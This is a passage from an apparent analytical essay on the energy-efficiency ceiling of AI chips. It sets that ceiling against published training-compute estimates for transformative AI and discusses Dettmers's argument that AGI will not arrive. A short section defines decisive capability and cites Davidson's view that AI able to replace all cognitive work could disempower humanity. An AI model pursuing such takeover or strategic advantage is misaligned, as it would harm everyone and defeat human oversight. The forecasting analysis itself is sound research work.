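Conventional logic at the standard voltage and the H100's power density of 86 W/cm² would perform 86 ÷ 2.4e-16 = 3.6e17 switching events per second per cm². The adiabatic chip would need about 3.5 times as much area to match that raw switching rate, while low-voltage conventional logic would need about 350 times as much.

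These results come from an equation-based model rather than circuit simulations. Frank and Edwards leave out leakage through the transistor gates and the additional circuitry that reversible logic needs. They also simulated shift registers, which only pass bits along, in two older manufacturing processes. The loss was as low as about 2 aJ per transistor, but these simulations didn't include the resonator. Frank has since joined Vaire Computing, a London company that develops reversible chips, so he has a commercial interest in the technology.

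If memory takes 30 to 66 percent of Rubin's power, eliminating all the chip's other energy use would make it only 1.5 to 3.3 times as efficient. Even with perfect adiabatic logic, a larger gain for the whole chip, such as 400-fold, would require memory access to use much less energy too.

Cost is another obstacle. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that an adiabatic chip running at half speed uses a quarter of the power, so two chips could do the original work with half the electricity. At the H100's 2023 price, the second chip would cost $30,000 and save about $1,500 in electricity over five years.

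### What test chips have shown

Measured savings are far smaller than the modelled ones. In 2006, Carbognani, Buergin and colleagues tested a 110,000-transistor chip that used a resonator for its clock signal (*Two-Phase Resonant Clocking for Ultra-Low-Power Hearing Aid Applications*). At 0.8 V, it used about 7.5 percent less energy than a conventional design. They found that much of the saving disappears at low supply voltages, where a conventional circuit is already efficient.

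Fully adiabatic logic has saved more energy at low speed. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites measurements of about a fivefold energy saving for one family of circuits, made in a 130 nm process and clocked at about 10 MHz.

Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built a small neural network at the University of Edinburgh that recognises arrows in images of 8 by 8 pixels. It has 16 artificial neurons and runs at 1 MHz. They report energy savings of 2.1- to 6.8-fold, but against a simulated conventional circuit, and after subtracting the losses of the power supply. Their simulations of both designs allow a fairer comparison. Over 30 operations and four test images, the conventional circuit used 5,129 picojoules (pJ) and the adiabatic one, with its supply, used 2,907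 pJ, a saving of

5,129 ÷ 2,907 = 1.8-fold.

The real chip used more energy than it did in simulation, so its true saving was probably smaller. The 6.8-fold figure comes from a run of 500 operations without recharging the supply. The supply's voltage fell during the run, which would have saved energy in a conventional circuit too.

Vaire's test chip, Ice River, is the most relevant to AI hardware because it runs at 500 MHz and has its resonator on the chip. Before the chip arrived, Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that simulations predicted a 50 percent energy saving. Kahn (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified the company's claims. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports a saving of about 30 percent in a test in August 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible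 Computing*, a secondary account, reports that a conventional circuit would use 1.77 times as much energy as Ice River to drive a set of capacitors and 1.41 times as much to run an adder. The adder figure corresponds to a saving of 1 − 1 ÷ 1.41 = 29 percent, which is consistent with the Science News report.

These are Vaire's own measurements of small test circuits. The 1.41-fold gain is modest, because a conventional adder could match it by lowering its supply voltage 16 percent. But the test shows that a complete system, including the resonator, can save energy at a useful speed. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs a computing company and has worked with Frank, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Vaire's engineers kept the logic simple to concentrate on the resonator, and they intend their second chip to compete on speed, power and area.

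Design software is another bottleneck. Thornton found few automatic tools for adiabatic circuits and none that minimised energy directly, so he wrote one. Its optional improvement steps reduced estimated energy by a median of 9 percent on circuits he hadn't used to develop the tool, but the estimate leaves out power supply losses.

### Analogue computing in memory

An analogue memory array can multiply without moving the weights. Each cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance. A voltage applied to a row of cells represents an input, and the current through each cell is the product of voltage and conductance. The wire along each column adds up the currents. A grid of 256 by 256 cells therefore performs 65,536 multiplications and as many additions in one step.

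The rest of the chip is digital, so converters must turn the inputs into voltages and the column currents back into numbers. An illustrative 8-bit converter that uses 2 pJ per conversion adds 2 ÷ 512 = 0.004 pJ, or about 4 femtojoules (fJ), to each of the 512 operations in a column. But memory cells hold only a few bits reliably, so one result can require many conversions. If two 4-bit cells share each 8-bit weight and the chip feeds in 8-bit inputs one bit at a time, each result needs 2 × 8 = 16 conversions, which add 62 fJ per operation. Rubin uses 103 fJ per FP8 operation in total, including memory, so conversion can use up much of the saving.

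When thermal noise is the limit, each extra bit of precision quadruples the minimum energy, because halving the smallest signal that a circuit can distinguish takes four times the capacitance.

Raghav and colleagues list a chip made in a 130 nm process that stores its weights as resistances. They print its energy as 0.0139 fJ per multiplication and addition, but probably meant 0.0139 pJ, or about 14 fJ. At the chip's 1.8 V, the printed energy could charge only about 20 nm of wire. NVIDIA's experimental 4-bit digital accelerator uses 21 fJ. The chips differ in precision and manufacturing process, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't show an advantage of 100-fold or more.

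The Edinburgh chip, which also computes with analogue signals, avoids most of the conversion problem because each neuron outputs a single bit, but its 6.8-fold saving doesn't include the energy used by the comparators that produce those bits. Analogue errors also affected its results. For about 10 percent of the test images, the chip's answer differed from the software version's in at least one test. Nearly all the faulty neurons were comparing two voltages that should have been less than 30 millivolts apart.

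Capacity is another limit for large AI models. The 130 nm resistive chip fits about 65,000 weights into 1.79 mm². At that density, a die the size of an H100 would hold about 30 million, and a model with 400 billion weights would need more than 13,000 such dies. Newer processes would greatly reduce that number. Training and the KV cache would remain difficult, because both require rewriting stored values frequently.

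### Optical computing

An optical processor encodes inputs in beams of light, multiplies them by changing each beam's brightness or phase, and adds the results in a detector. The light travels without charging wires. But memory and most other operations remain electronic, so the processor has to convert every input to light and every result back to an electrical signal.

The energy of optical links gives a rough idea of the cost. At 5 pJ per bit, the low end for links built into a processor's package, converting a 4-bit number to light and back takes 20 pJ. An optical grid with N inputs and N outputs does 2N² operations for N such conversions, so each operation uses

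20 × N ÷ (2N²) = 10 ÷ N pJ.

Matching Rubin's 51 fJ would take a grid of about 200 by 200. Matching the 0.21 fJ at the central CMOS ceiling would take one of about 48,000 by 48,000, which would be nearly half a metre across if each optical element were 10 micrometres wide. Better converters would shrink the grid in proportion. This estimate leaves out the lasers and the conversion between analogue and digital values.

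### Superconducting logic

Superconducting wires have no resistance, and superconducting circuits represent bits with small currents or magnetic fields instead of nodes charged to 0.7 V. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a memory bit that stores its state in a single superconducting whirlpool of current. At −269°C (about 4 K), the bit uses an estimated five times the minimum energy that physics allows.

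The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so at 4 K it is about 72 times lower than at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator needs about 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K to a room at 300 K. Including that work, a bit that uses five times the limit at 4 K needs 72 times as much energy in total, which is five times the room-temperature limit. Cooling therefore gives no advantage relative to the Landauer limit.

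Superconducting circuits could still be far more efficient than today's CMOS, which operates well above that limit. Amir reports a claimed million-fold advantage over current chips before refrigeration. A refrigerator running at an illustrative 20 percent of ideal efficiency would use about 360 joules to remove each joule of heat, reducing the advantage to about 2,800-fold. The estimate covers only one memory bit, not the circuits that read it, the logic or the links to the rest of a computer. If the system still kept its AI model in ordinary DRAM, reading the model would take as much energy as before.

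### From laboratory to volume production

New transistor designs have taken years to reach the market, even when they fitted into existing factories. Researchers demonstrated the FinFET in the late 1990s, and Intel began volume production in 2011. The step from a demonstrated chip to the market can be shorter. IBM showed a 2 nm chip with nanosheet transistors in 2021, and the industry's roadmap scheduled that generation for 2025. IBM expects its newest design, which stacks transistors and was shown in June 2026, to reach the market in as little as five years (Lee, 2026, *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*). It is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than the 2021 chip.

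Adiabatic CMOS has taken longer. The first fully adiabatic logic family dates from 1993, and Ice River, which Frank calls the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip resonant power supply, came 32 years later. Ice River uses a commercial 22 nm process, so manufacturing was not the obstacle. A competitive product would still need better design tools and a complete processor.

Superconducting chips would also need new factories and large refrigeration plants. If the memory bit reported in 2026 took as long to reach volume production as the FinFET did, it would get there around 2038.

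## Computation available at the ceiling and the levels thought decisive

The total computation available to a developer is the efficiency of its chips multiplied by the energy it can buy. Several authors have estimated how many FLOP a very powerful AI would require.

Decisive capability is AI capability sufficient to give its holder, or the AI itself, an overwhelming strategic advantage. Nobody has established how much computation it takes. The published estimates are for milestones that are easier to define, such as matching the human brain or automating all cognitive work, and they are only proxies for decisive capability.

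### What would count as decisive

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) comes closest to linking a proxy with decisive capability. It models how quickly AI could go from performing 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to performing all of them. Davidson believes that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive output, it could very likely "permanently disempower all of humanity if it wanted to". This is his own judgement rather than a result of the model, and he lists an AI takeover among the events that his framework cannot predict directly.

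A fixed threshold exists only if an AI above a certain level is dangerous whatever its rivals have. If danger depends on the lead over rivals, no number of FLOP is decisive, because any level stops being an advantage once someone else has more. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) takes the first view of catastrophic attacks. It argues that one or a few AIs as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann could probably create a new pandemic. Larger AIs in responsible hands might not prevent this, because their owners might not use them for defence or might fail to coordinate. On that view, the threshold could be well below full automation.

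### Running an AI that matches a brain

Running a trained AI takes far less computation than training it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. The method he finds most informative counts signals between neurons. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each of which passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. The range is therefore

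1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s to 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 1e21. The higher figure is close to the limit set by Landauer's principle, under which a brain that uses 20 W at body temperature can erase at most 20 ÷ 3e-21 = 7e21 bits per second. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not airtight.

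*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a lower requirement, with 1e14 FLOP/s considered more than enough. Its author assumes fewer signals per second and one FLOP for each. The author also argues that running the brain's learning algorithm directly would take much less computation than simulating neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it could simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. The author suggests a saving of perhaps 100-fold but admits to not justifying the number, and gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. For comparison, the author cites a median forecast of 3e17 FLOP/s from the forecasting site Metaculus, which is 3,000 times higher than 1e14, though for an easier test of ability.

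In FP16, one gigawatt of Rubin chips performs 2.2e12 FLOP/J × 1e9 W = 2.2e21 FLOP/s at peak. The table divides this by several estimates of one brain's computation. It also shows a low ceiling of 10 times Rubin's efficiency, near the top of Frank and Edwards's range, and Ho and colleagues' central ceiling of 130 times Rubin's FP16 efficiency.

| FLOP/s per brain | Rubin | Low ceiling (10×) | Central ceiling (130×) |
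|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 220 million | 2.2 billion | 29 billion |
| 1e15 | 2.2 million | 22 million | 290 million |
| 1e17 | 22,000 | 220,000 | 2.9 million |
| 1e21 | 2 | 22 | 290 |

If a brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, a gigawatt already provides the arithmetic of about two million brains, or 0.9 million at 40 percent utilisation. At full utilisation, the arithmetic of one brain takes 1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 2.2e12 FLOP/s per watt = 450 W. This would fall to 45 W at the low ceiling and to 3.4 W at the central ceiling, which is less than the 20 W that a brain uses.

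These equivalents are based only on arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, but chips generating text for a few users do not. The hardware also needs a trained model, and he did not estimate how hard it would be to create one.

### Training estimates based on biology

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimates are based on six biological comparisons, or anchors, and all assume the algorithms of 2020.

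The lifetime anchor assumes an AI must do about as much computation as a person's brain does by the age of 32. At 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, that is 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised the median about 1,000-fold, partly because AI systems have needed far more experience than people to learn. She then raised it to 1e28, reasoning that if much less were enough, some company would already have trained such an AI.

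The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra takes a tiny worm, the nematode, as the typical ancestor and gets

1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP.

Three more anchors start from a neural network that runs at 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has about 3e14 parameters. They differ in the horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the training process needs to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. If a program learns to predict the next word, it finds out almost at once. If it learns to run a company, it might take years. The training requirement is the running speed times the horizon length times the number of horizon-length pieces of experience. For her medium horizon, centred on about nine hours (3.2e4 seconds), the median is 3e34 FLOP, which implies about 1e14 pieces:

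1e16 × 3.2e4 × 1e14 ≈ 3e34 FLOP.

The same calculation gives 3e31 FLOP for a short horizon of 32 seconds and 3e37 FLOP for a long horizon of one year. Cotra's medians are about 1e31 and 1e38. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives 1e32 and 1e37, so these medians are reliable only to within a factor of ten. Cotra considers horizon length her largest uncertainty, with anything from one second to several years plausible.

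The genome anchor assumes the same running speed and a horizon of years, but only 7.5e8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its median is 3e33 FLOP. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact network.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra gives 30 percent weight to the medium horizon, 20 to the long, 15 to the short, 10 each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 5 to the lifetime anchor. The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

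### The requirement for full automation

Davidson extended Cotra's framework. His best guess is that training an AI to perform all cognitive tasks would take 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that 1e32 FLOP would be enough for 20 percent of them. He thinks the gap between these two requirements could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude. His figures are not independent of Cotra's, because he uses the same distribution of training requirements when he compares his forecast dates with hers.

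In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post on the same work, Davidson calls his median of 1e36 "pretty large" and considers what would follow from a median of about 1e31. The two medians differ by a factor of about 100,000, far more than the factor of 13 between the low and central ceilings for chips.

Training such a model is a harder requirement to meet than running it, because a developer able to train it could also run many copies. Hardware that performs 1e31 FLOP in a year runs at 1e31 ÷ 3.16e7 = 3.2e23 FLOP/s. At 1e16 FLOP/s per copy, that hardware could run 32 million copies after training. Hardware that could meet the 1e36 requirement in a year could run about 3 trillion.

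### What a gigawatt supplies in a year

At 40 percent utilisation, one gigawatt of Rubin chips running for a year in FP16 performs

2.2e12 FLOP/J × 1e9 W × 3.16e7 s × 0.4 = 2.8e28 FLOP.

The utilisation is realistic for a well-run project. A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI says that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. That works out to

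4e25 ÷ (16,000 × 9.89e14 × 72 × 86,400) = 41 percent.

At the 20 percent that Together AI considers typical, the supply would halve.

The calculation assumes that the chips receive the whole gigawatt. If only 60 percent of a site's power reaches the computing equipment, as in NVIDIA's example, the supply falls to 1.7e28 FLOP. Switching the number format to FP8 has a larger effect, multiplying the supply by 4.4, to 1.2e29 FLOP before site overheads and 7.4e28 after them.

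The adjusted figure agrees well with a separate projection. Epoch AI expected that a training run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would use FP8, last three times as long as Llama's and draw 6 GW in total. Per gigawatt-year, this is

2e29 ÷ (6 × 216 ÷ 365) = 5.6e28 FLOP.

The next table shows the yearly supply of FP16 computation at each power level, assuming 40 percent utilisation and no overheads. All the power levels except the last come from Epoch AI.

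| Power for one year | Rubin | Low ceiling | Central ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 2.8e28 | 2.8e29 | 3.6e30 |
| 5 GW, largest single campus expected by 2030 | 1.4e29 | 1.4e30 | 1.8e31 |
| 45 GW, upper estimate for one US developer across many sites | 1.3e30 | 1.3e31 | 1.6e32 |
| 477 GW, average US electricity generation in 2023 | 1.3e31 | 1.3e32 | 1.7e33 |
| 15,800 GW, the world's primary energy use in 2021 | 4.4e32 | 4.4e33 | 5.8e34 |

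The last row corresponds to an upper limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for a year-long training run. They multiplied their FP16 ceiling by the 5e20 J of primary energy that the world consumed in 2021:

2.9e14 FLOP/J × 5e20 J = 1.5e35 FLOP,

which they round to 1e35. Their figure is higher than the one in the table because they assume full utilisation. It is also generous about energy, since primary energy includes the heat that power stations lose when they burn fuel to make electricity. The uncertainty in the ceiling, a factor of five either way, gives a range of about 3e34 to 7e35 FLOP.

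Ho and colleagues offer this number to show what energy alone would allow, and note that cost and the difficulty of building such large clusters would also matter. Communication delays would limit a single training run much sooner. A run consists of many steps that must happen in order, and each step takes a minimum time because signals must pass through the network of chips. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount the returns diminish. Epoch AI estimates that these delays would limit a run on modern hardware to between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP. One gigawatt at the central ceiling would reach the bottom of that range. A run of 1e35 FLOP would be 1,000 times the top of the range, so it would need faster links, a different network design or larger steps, however efficient the chips were.

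### Requirements compared with supply

The table compares the estimated training requirements, all for 2020 algorithms, with four levels of supply. Each cell shows the requirement as a multiple of the supply, or "Below" if the requirement is less than the supply.

| Training requirement (FLOP) | 1 GW-year, Rubin (2.8e28) | 1 GW-year, low ceiling (2.8e29) | 1 GW-year, central ceiling (3.6e30) | All primary energy (1e35) |
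|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor, 1e28 | below | below | below | below |
| Short horizon, 1e31 | 360 | 36 | 2.8 | below |
| 20 percent of tasks, 1e32 | 3,600 | 360 | 28 | below |
| Genome anchor, 3e33 | 110,000 | 11,000 | 830 | below |
| Medium horizon, 3e34 | 1.1e6 | 110,000 | 8,300 | below |
| All cognitive tasks, 1e36 | 3.6e7 | 3.6e6 | 280,000 | 10 |
| Long horizon, 1e38 | 3.6e9 | 3.6e8 | 2.8e7 | 1,000 |
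| Evolution anchor, 1e41 | 3.6e12 | 3.6e11 | 2.8e10 | 1e6 |

At all three efficiencies, one gigawatt-year meets only the lifetime requirement. At the central ceiling, three gigawatt-years would meet the short-horizon requirement, or one if training uses FP8. The world's primary energy would cover the medians of anchors that together carry 60 percent of Cotra's weight. That percentage is crude because each anchor is a distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, and the table uses only its median.

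Davidson's requirement for full automation is ten times the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated. Taken at face value, this would mean that conventional chips could never train an AI capable of full automation within a year. But the requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, while the limit is for chips that do not yet exist.

### Correcting for better algorithms

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If algorithms have become ten times more efficient since 2020, a run of 1e35 FLOP today achieves as much as a run of 1e36 FLOP would have then. The table applies four rates of algorithmic progress to the period from 2020 to 2026. Its last column shows the power needed to meet the corrected requirement in a year, at the central ceiling and 40 percent utilisation.

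| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain in six years | FLOP to automate all cognitive tasks | Power for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 2^(6 ÷ 2.5) = 5.3 | 1.9e35 | 52,000 GW |
| Doubling every 16 months | 2^(72 ÷ 16) = 23 | 4.4e34 | 12,000 GW |
| Doubling every year | 2^6 = 64 | 1.6e34 | 4,300 GW |
| Tripling every year | 3^6 = 730 | 1.4e33 | 380 GW |

For AI that can do all cognitive tasks, Davidson uses the slowest rate. He calls it conservative because most measurements in specific fields show a doubling every one to two years. The 16-month figure comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2019. The fastest rate is an Epoch AI estimate cited in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast.

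At the slowest rate, the requirement remains just above the limit set by world primary energy. At the other three it falls below the limit, and at the fastest it is about 70 times lower. The 380 GW in the last row is less than average US electricity output. Chip efficiency still matters a great deal at that rate, because the same training run on Rubin chips would need about 49,000 GW, three times the world's primary energy use.

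Choosing among these rates is difficult because nobody has measured progress on the relevant task. Cotra started from the image-recognition result and assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that nobody had yet trained. According to the retrospective, she adjusted in the wrong direction, because algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains, and image recognition was an easy one. This explains the gap between the forecasts and later measurements, but it doesn't show that progress on today's models carries over in full to an AI that could do all cognitive work.

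Algorithmic progress must also have a limit. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software could improve by about 12 more orders of magnitude. Five of these are the gap between the 1e29 FLOP it assumed for training GPT-6 and the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime. The rest depend on guesses about how far better data and algorithms could surpass human learning.

The correction lowers the other requirements too. If algorithms have improved 730-fold, the short-horizon anchor falls to 1.4e28 FLOP, half of what one gigawatt of Rubin chips supplies in a year. The requirement for 20 percent of cognitive tasks falls to 1.4e29 FLOP, which five gigawatts of Rubin chips would supply in a year. The medium-horizon anchor falls to 4.1e31 FLOP, which would take a year on about 1,500 gigawatts of Rubin chips or 11 gigawatts of chips at the central ceiling.

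### What existing training runs suggest

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2e25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and Meta used 4e25 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Epoch AI found that training computation grew about fourfold a year. Extrapolating that trend from GPT-4's release in 2023 gives about 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest runs of 2026, and extrapolating from Llama's in 2024 gives about 6e26. One gigawatt-year of Rubin chips would supply about 20 to 45 times as much.

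A training run of 1e27 FLOP is equivalent to one of between 5e27 and 7e29 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, depending on how fast algorithms have improved. The upper value is 70 times the lifetime anchor's median, yet the retrospective describes 2026 as a time before anyone has invented AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work. If algorithms have improved fast enough to reach the upper value, the lifetime anchor is probably too low. The evidence is not conclusive, because Cotra's milestone concerns an AI's effect on the world, which could come well after its training.

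Today's AI systems can do much longer tasks than Cotra's short horizon might suggest. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks of different lengths, which show AI completing tasks that take people hours and approaching those that take a day. On this evidence, the retrospective rules out the short horizon and gives hours to days as the most plausible range, which is close to Cotra's medium horizon.

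That inference is weak because METR's horizon is the length of task that a finished model can complete, while Cotra's is the amount of experience that training needs for each piece of feedback. A model could learn mostly from short-horizon feedback, such as predicting the next word, and then apply its skills to tasks that take hours. Cotra considered this possibility in 2020. If current models work this way, METR's results favour the short horizon and a lower training requirement.

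The largest change to the forecasts since 2023 has been in the growth rate, not the requirement. The retrospective reports that John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements in 2025. Physical computation for the largest training runs was growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms were improving threefold, so effective compute was growing nearly 11-fold. With these rates, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

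A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. Starting from 7e29 FLOP of effective compute in 2026, growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach 1e36 in about six years, or 2032. Davidson's model also includes AI's own contribution to research, which would bring the date forward. By 2032, twelve years of threefold progress would have reduced the physical requirement to

1e36 ÷ 3^12 = 1.9e30 FLOP.

Supplying this in one year would take about 67 GW of Rubin chips, 7 GW of chips at the low ceiling or 0.5 GW of chips at the central ceiling. If algorithms improved only at Davidson's slower rate, the physical requirement in 2032 would still be 3.6e34 FLOP, and supplying that in one year would take about 9,900 GW even with chips at the central ceiling.

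## The argument that a near ceiling rules out decisive AI

If chips are close to their maximum efficiency, developers might run out of computation before AI could give anyone decisive power. The argument needs five premises:

1. Chip efficiency will soon stop improving.
2. No successor technology will arrive in time.
3. Building more chips cannot make up for this.
4. Better software cannot make up for it either.
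5. Decisive capability needs more computation than remains available.

The first four premises are meant to cap effective compute, which is a product of three factors:

effective compute = FLOP/J × joules × gain from better software.

A cap on FLOP/J limits the product only if the other two factors are also close to their limits.

The argument is older than current AI systems. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* describes a version in which transistors have almost stopped improving and much larger clusters would be uneconomical, but rejects the conclusion that scaling therefore cannot take AI much further.

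### Dettmers's version

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) contains the fullest recent version of this argument. Tim Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI. He wrote in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, January 2026) that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips implement his findings on low-precision formats. He left that field in 2024, partly because efficiency research was reaching diminishing returns.

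His argument starts with the cost of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but they do much less for the movement of numbers to the place where a chip combines them. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s on one chip, but memory could not keep it supplied. With Rubin's 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, a program would need

1e19 ÷ 22e12 ≈ 450,000 operations per byte

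to keep such a chip busy, compared with about 1,600 for Rubin in FP4. He also says the cost of movement grows with the square of the distance. That is too strong for energy, because a wire's capacitance grows only in proportion to its length.

According to Dettmers, GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, matrix instructions, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He expects any further change to number formats to be a trade-off between memory and speed. Better memory, packaging and rack design could still help, but he thinks rack-level gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

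Dettmers then applies the general rule that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. As long as chips improved exponentially, developers could make steady progress at roughly steady cost. Without those improvements, each step costs several times as much as the last. In December 2025 he concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" left.

He thinks superintelligence would face the same limits. It could not speed up the manufacture and testing of memory. He considers the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, close to physically optimal, so superintelligence would find little to improve there. In his view, it would fill gaps in capability without extending the frontier.

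### Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied the same month. According to Together AI's summary of his essay, training often runs at only about 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, so developers could get much more computation from the chips they already have.

Perfect utilisation would raise 20 percent fivefold. Training computation has grown about fourfold a year, so a fivefold gain equals

ln 5 ÷ ln 4 = 1.2 years

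of growth. Reaching a more realistic 40 percent would be worth six months. Fu's figure therefore shows that Dettmers's limit is somewhat further away, but not that there is no limit.

Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. The models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, and the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs was not yet visible. 100,000 Rubin chips have a peak FP16 speed of 4e20 FLOP/s, 25 times that of the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B. The larger number of chips accounts for a factor of 6.3 of this increase, higher power per chip for 2.6, and better efficiency for only 1.6. Models could therefore keep improving for some time after chip efficiency stalls.

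Dettmers and Fu debated their essays in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers stressed the resources needed to move data, while Fu stressed the unused capacity of current chips. They agreed that AI agents were already useful. Fu said agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip is used. He regards writing them as one of the hardest tests in programming. If Fu is right about agents, AI can help make fuller use of the chips it runs on.

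### The forecast after ten months

Dettmers's forecast runs to the end of 2026 or 2027, so it is too early to judge. His view of chips has held up fairly well. In FP16, Rubin is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which is four years older, although in FP8 it is 3.4 times as efficient.

The gain in FP4 was smaller than NVIDIA's early figures suggested. SemiAnalysis reported that Rubin would reach 50 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4, more than three times the speed of the previous generation's B300. NVIDIA now lists a dense rating of 35 petaFLOP/s, which makes the gain about 2.1-fold.

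Saying that chips "no longer improve" is still an exaggeration. Epoch AI's comparison of the A100 with the B200 shows a threefold gain in energy efficiency between 2020 and 2024, after the supposed peak. But Dettmers's claim is about performance per dollar, which doesn't necessarily rise when a chip becomes more energy-efficient.

Model capability has kept rising in 2026, and AI is now approaching day-long tasks in METR's measurements. This has happened despite slow progress in same-format efficiency, because developers have also increased power and improved algorithms.

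Recent growth rates show how much each factor contributes. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* puts the growth in power at leading developers at about threefold a year. Chip efficiency has grown about 1.4-fold and algorithms about threefold, by Epoch AI's estimates. Effective compute therefore grows by

3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year,

or 1.10 orders of magnitude. With no gain in chip efficiency, it would grow ninefold, or 0.95 orders of magnitude, which is 13 percent slower. If power also stopped growing, the rate would fall to 0.48 orders of magnitude, less than half the present one. The halt in chip efficiency that Dettmers describes would therefore be hard to notice until developers also ran short of power or money.

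### Waiting for a successor

The premise that no successor will arrive in time is plausible for the next few years. The best measured saving from a complete adiabatic circuit at a useful speed is about 1.4-fold, and other new devices need years of development or new factories. A reader commenting on Dettmers's essay objects that he ignores analogue devices such as memristors, which store values as electrical resistance. The objection is fair, but analogue test chips do not yet show the advantage the reader expects, which is several orders of magnitude.

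A technology that reached the market in 2040 would be too late for a race that ends in 2032, but it would undermine the claim that AGI will never happen. Dettmers's essay does not rule out a successor on that timescale.

### Building more chips

Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* gives the computation used in a training run as the product of training time, number of processors, peak speed and utilisation. Chip design mainly affects peak speed. A developer whose chips have stopped improving can still buy more of them or run them for longer.

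Developers are now doing this on a large scale. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that OpenAI had about 2 GW of computing power at the end of 2025 and will plausibly have more than 4 GW at the end of 2026. It projects that Anthropic will go from at least 1 GW to about 3 GW. These figures are based on company statements and interpolation.

Growth at this rate cannot last long. Starting from 4 GW and tripling every year, a developer would reach 45 GW, Epoch AI's upper estimate for one US developer in 2030, after

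ln(45 ÷ 4) ÷ ln 3 = 2.2 years,

in early 2029. Two years later it would need as much electricity as the United States generated in 2023.

Money could run out first. One gigawatt supplies 1.4 million H100s, which cost $43 billion at the 2023 price of $30,000 each. Chips for 45 GW would cost $1.9 trillion. Most of that price is the producer's markup. Manufacturing an H100 costs a little more than $3,000, so a state or a company that made its own chips might pay closer to $200 billion.

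*The case for AGI by 2030* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at growth in investment and the research workforce. At current growth rates, both hit bottlenecks around 2030, so AI developers will probably either reach AGI by about then or see progress slow considerably. More chips can therefore make up for stalled efficiency for several years, but not indefinitely. This supports Dettmers's point about exponential costs, though the limit looks further away than 2027.

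### Better software

Dettmers argues that related software ideas bring diminishing returns, and that changes to attention in particular can achieve very little. But his own work suggests there is more room for improvement in whole systems. In 2024 he started with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. The model often miscopied function names, and adding a search that matched its attempts to real names raised its score to 7 percent. Making sure that it closed its commands properly raised the score to 14 percent, and further changes brought it to 24 percent, almost level with GPT-4o at the time.

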